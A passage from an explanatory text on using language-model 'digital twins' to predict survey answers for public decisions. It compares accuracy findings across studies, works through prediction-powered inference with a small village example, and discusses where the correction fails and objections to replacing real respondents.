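| | Bafna and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues, demographics only | Park and colleagues, interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in averages | 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 (median) | 0.35 standard deviations | 0.31 standard deviations | 0.16 standard deviations |
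| Spread | Variance of 0.06 instead of 0.10 | Too small for 154 of 164 outcomes | 70% of the real standard deviation | 87% of the real standard deviation |
| Individuals | Not tested | Correlation of 0.20 | 60.4% of answers correct | 72.8% of answers correct |

**Averages.** The Baltimore predictions ranked the 22 questions by average answer in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Two simple statistical forecasts from the 2025 answers had correlations of 0.22 and 0.19. The averages from random halves of the real respondents correlated at 0.98, so almost all of the remaining error came from the model. One of the largest errors was on where people would like to live in three years, where the predicted average was 0.20 and the real one was 0.51.

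Running more twins does not remove such errors. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of all their twins was about as accurate as the average of ten real people. By the same rough conversion, the average answer of the richest simulations in Park and colleagues' revised paper is about as accurate as the average of 40 people. The errors can also favour particular policies. Peng's twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better health care for everyone, which would bias the results towards the hospital plan.

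Simulated people's answers vary less than real people's. Suppose the predicted standard deviation for the database state is 70% of the real one, so the two halves of the population get predicted utilities of 0.71 and 0.29 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The average is still 0.5, but the geometric mean rises from 0.40 to 0.45 and the worst-off person's utility from 0.20 to 0.29. A government that cares about inequality would therefore overrate plans that divide people. Training GPT-4.1 on an earlier Baltimore survey raised the correlation between the predicted and real rankings of questions by variance from 0.31 to 0.44, but the predicted variances were still too small.

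**Individuals.** Peng's digital twins, which were given hundreds of a person's answers, scored 0.748 on a measure where perfect accuracy scores 1 and random answers score 0.629. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic traits, so the hundreds of answers added almost nothing on this measure. They did help predict how people differ from one another, raising the correlation between predicted and actual answers from 0.145 to 0.20. Changing the model and its settings raised it to 0.23 at best.

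The interview-based results look better, but a simple baseline also scores fairly high. With both interviews and surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted people's answers 92% as accurately as people reproduced their own. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer scores 75% on this measure. In economic games with real money, the same simulations were slightly less accurate than guessing the average choice for every person.

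A high correlation can also be misleading. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes correlation across people on one question from correlation across questions for one person. If nearly everyone rates a flood below a new clinic, a model can achieve a high correlation of the second kind for each person even if it can't predict how people differ.

**Groups and minorities.** In Baltimore, the model ranked questions fairly well by the gap between Black and White residents (0.68) but not by the gap between conservatives and liberals (0.08). The real ideological gaps were so small that two halves of the human sample agreed on their order only at 0.35. Peng's twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views that weren't moderate. In Park and colleagues' revised paper, when the model had only demographics, accuracy differed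 by 7.9 percentage points between the best and worst predicted ideological groups. With interviews and surveys, the difference was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. Gaps by race were 1.8 to 3.6 points.

**New situations.** An earlier study tested the twins Peng's team used on questions similar to familiar surveys and experiments. The twins matched people's answers 88% as often as people repeated their own. They did worse in the new studies. For example, they reproduced people's tendency to keep a default option in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed one.

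Imam's tests suggest that predictions need an anchor in real answers or behaviour. When given the national result for a new question, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted European groups' answers well. On average, 3.3% of a group's predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones. No such result exists for a predicted state. Imam's own model predicted that 11.8% of riders affected by a planned metro closure would change their behaviour when it started from a conventional estimate of 9.3%. Without that estimate, it predicted 45%, and the length of the delays barely affected the prediction. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows which figure is closest.

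### Correcting predictions with a random sample

A government can still use inaccurate predictions if it measures their average error on real people. Prediction-powered inference does this by averaging the model's predictions over the population and adding the average error in a random human sample:

$$\hat W=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-f_i)$$

Here f is a predicted utility, u is the utility the person reports, N is the number of people with predictions and n is the number of people asked. As an illustration, suppose a model makes these predictions for the village's fully staffed clinic:

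| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Prediction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Utility minus prediction | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.10 |

If the government asks Carla and Eva, their average error is −0.2, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The plain average of their answers would have been 0.55, which is further from the true 0.70. Across all ten panels of two, the corrected estimates and the plain averages both average exactly 0.70, but the corrected estimates range from 0.55 to 0.85 and the plain averages from 0.45 to 0.90.

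The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the model predicts poorly. The expected value of the second term is the population's average utility minus its average prediction, so adding the average prediction leaves the average utility. For example, if the model predicts 1 for everybody, the estimate is 1 plus the sample's average utility minus 1. This equals the sample's average utility, which is the estimate we would get without the model.

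Predictions that are mostly noise would leave the estimate unbiased but make it less precise. To avoid this, the government can multiply every prediction in the formula by a weight λ. If there are many more predictions than respondents, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac1n\left(\sigma_u^2-2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_u\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right)$$

where σ_u and σ_f are the standard deviations of utilities and predictions, and ρ is the correlation between them. The best weight is λ = ρσ_u/σ_f, which reduces the variance to

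$$\frac{\sigma_u^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

With a correlation of 0.7, this is 0.51 times the variance without predictions, so the government needs 51% as many people for the same precision. For example, if utilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating their average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 1,540 people without predictions, or about 780 with them, by the normal approximation. If the model makes predictions for only ten times as many people as answer, the government needs 55% as many people instead of 51%.

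In practice, λ has to be estimated from the data, and using the same answers to do this adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces this family of methods to classical survey sampling, where statisticians had long used predictions to make estimates from random samples more precise.

The saving appears only in calculations that use the variance, such as those based on Bernstein's inequality. The earlier figure of 720 people comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, but errors can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the same guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality would take about four times as many people, not half as many.

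The method suits the design in which each person judges one random predicted state and the model predicts utilities for millions of other random pairs of a person and a state. For power means between the average and the worst-off rule, several people judge the same state, and the correction applies to their transformed utilities. The correction doesn't work for the worst-off rule, because the lowest utility can't be determined from a measured average error.

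How much a real government would save depends on the correlation it can achieve:

| Correlation | People needed, compared with no predictions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19% |

In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tried the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, using census traits for more than 3 million people. Predictions from statistical models trained on earlier surveys made the human samples as informative as samples 12% larger for health questions and 7.5% larger for opinion questions. The best language models gave gains below 3%. A correlation of 0.7 between predictions and people's answers would have given a gain of 96%.

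Language models' one advantage was that they didn't need training answers. Without any, GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about as good as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 people. This matters for predicted states, which no earlier survey has covered.

Richer descriptions could bring the correlation closer to 0.7. In Park and colleagues' revised paper, predictions based on interviews and surveys correlated at 0.64 with people's answers to questions with ordered options, by a measure designed for such answers. But the formula requires predictions for many more people than the government asks each time, and few countries have two-hour interviews with their citizens on file. A government could interview a random 10,000 people once, then ask a different random 1,000 of them about each new set of states. If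 it paid each participant $60, as Park's team did, payments for the interviews would total $600,000, which may be worthwhile if the same people help with many decisions.

### Where the correction fails

The cancellation works only if the people who answer are a random sample of the people the predictions cover. In the database example, the panel had too many people who trust the government, so its average was 0.65 instead of 0.50. Suppose a model that has no information about trust predicts 0.6 for everyone. Its predictions for the panel are too low by 0.05 on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, which has the same error as the panel's average.

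Meng's formula for self-selection still applies, with prediction errors in place of utilities. The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether people whose utilities the model underestimates are more willing to answer than people whose utilities it overestimates. A better model helps by making the prediction errors smaller. If the government knew how much each citizen trusted it and the model used that information, the predictions would be 0.8 and 0.2, the errors would be zero and the estimate would be right. But Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not by itself correct for people who refuse to take part in a survey or whom the survey never reaches.

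The sample must also cover the states the estimate is about. An average error measured on budgets for roads and clinics may be useless for a database of medical records, because the model's predicted answers can be too favorable for one and too unfavorable for the other.

An AI that searches for good states makes this problem worse. Suppose 1,000 states all have a true welfare of 0.5, and the model's errors vary randomly between them with a standard deviation of 0.05. The state with the highest prediction will score about 0.66 on average. If the government asked people about a random selection of the states, it would find an average error close to zero, so correcting for it would barely change the 0.66. The government has to ask new people about the state the AI chose.

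### Replacing people

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews a more fundamental objection to simulated respondents than inaccuracy. Researchers in cognitive science and psychology warn that plausible language is not the same as valid evidence about people. For example, a simulated respondent can give a fluent reason for disliking the database even if no real person has that reason.

Simulation also brings back strong assumptions about utilities, because a model has to predict a person's utility from a description. Two people with the same eight traits in the simulated assembly would cast the same votes, apart from random variation. This resembles training one reward model for everybody, except that the language model's assumptions are harder to find. People can't inspect them and object to them as they could with the weights in a weighted sum of health, income and safety.

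Even a perfectly accurate prediction from last year's interviews would not let people refuse, change their minds or raise something the question left out, as they can when a government asks them. Simulated respondents have no stake in the result, so using them may avoid the exaggeration of real ones, but it gives more influence to whoever writes the model's instructions. The different wording for simulated Democrats and Republicans shows how easily a few words could affect a whole population's predicted votes.

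Defenders can reply that human samples can be used to audit the model. If its errors for a state have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 60 random people are enough to measure the average error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Without any assumption about the errors, it takes about 2,950 people. Wei and Zhu accept simulation only if its validity comes from a random human survey. In *Artificial Utopia*, Oswald (2025) proposes simulating citizens' assemblies to test new democratic institutions before trying them on real people, rather than to replace anyone.

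The reply addresses the objection about inaccuracy better than the objection about people having a say. An audit of 60 people can show that the average is right even if the model is badly wrong about a small minority. Checking 20 groups separately to the same precision would take about 1,200 people. Taking part in an audit gives citizens influence only if the government must act on their answers.

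As with a learned model of utilities, the safest use of a language model is probably to screen plans before a new random panel judges the remaining ones. If the model screens out a plan that most people would have liked, the panel never sees it, and no correction to the ratings of the remaining plans can recover it. The government should therefore also send the panel some plans chosen at random from those the model rejected.
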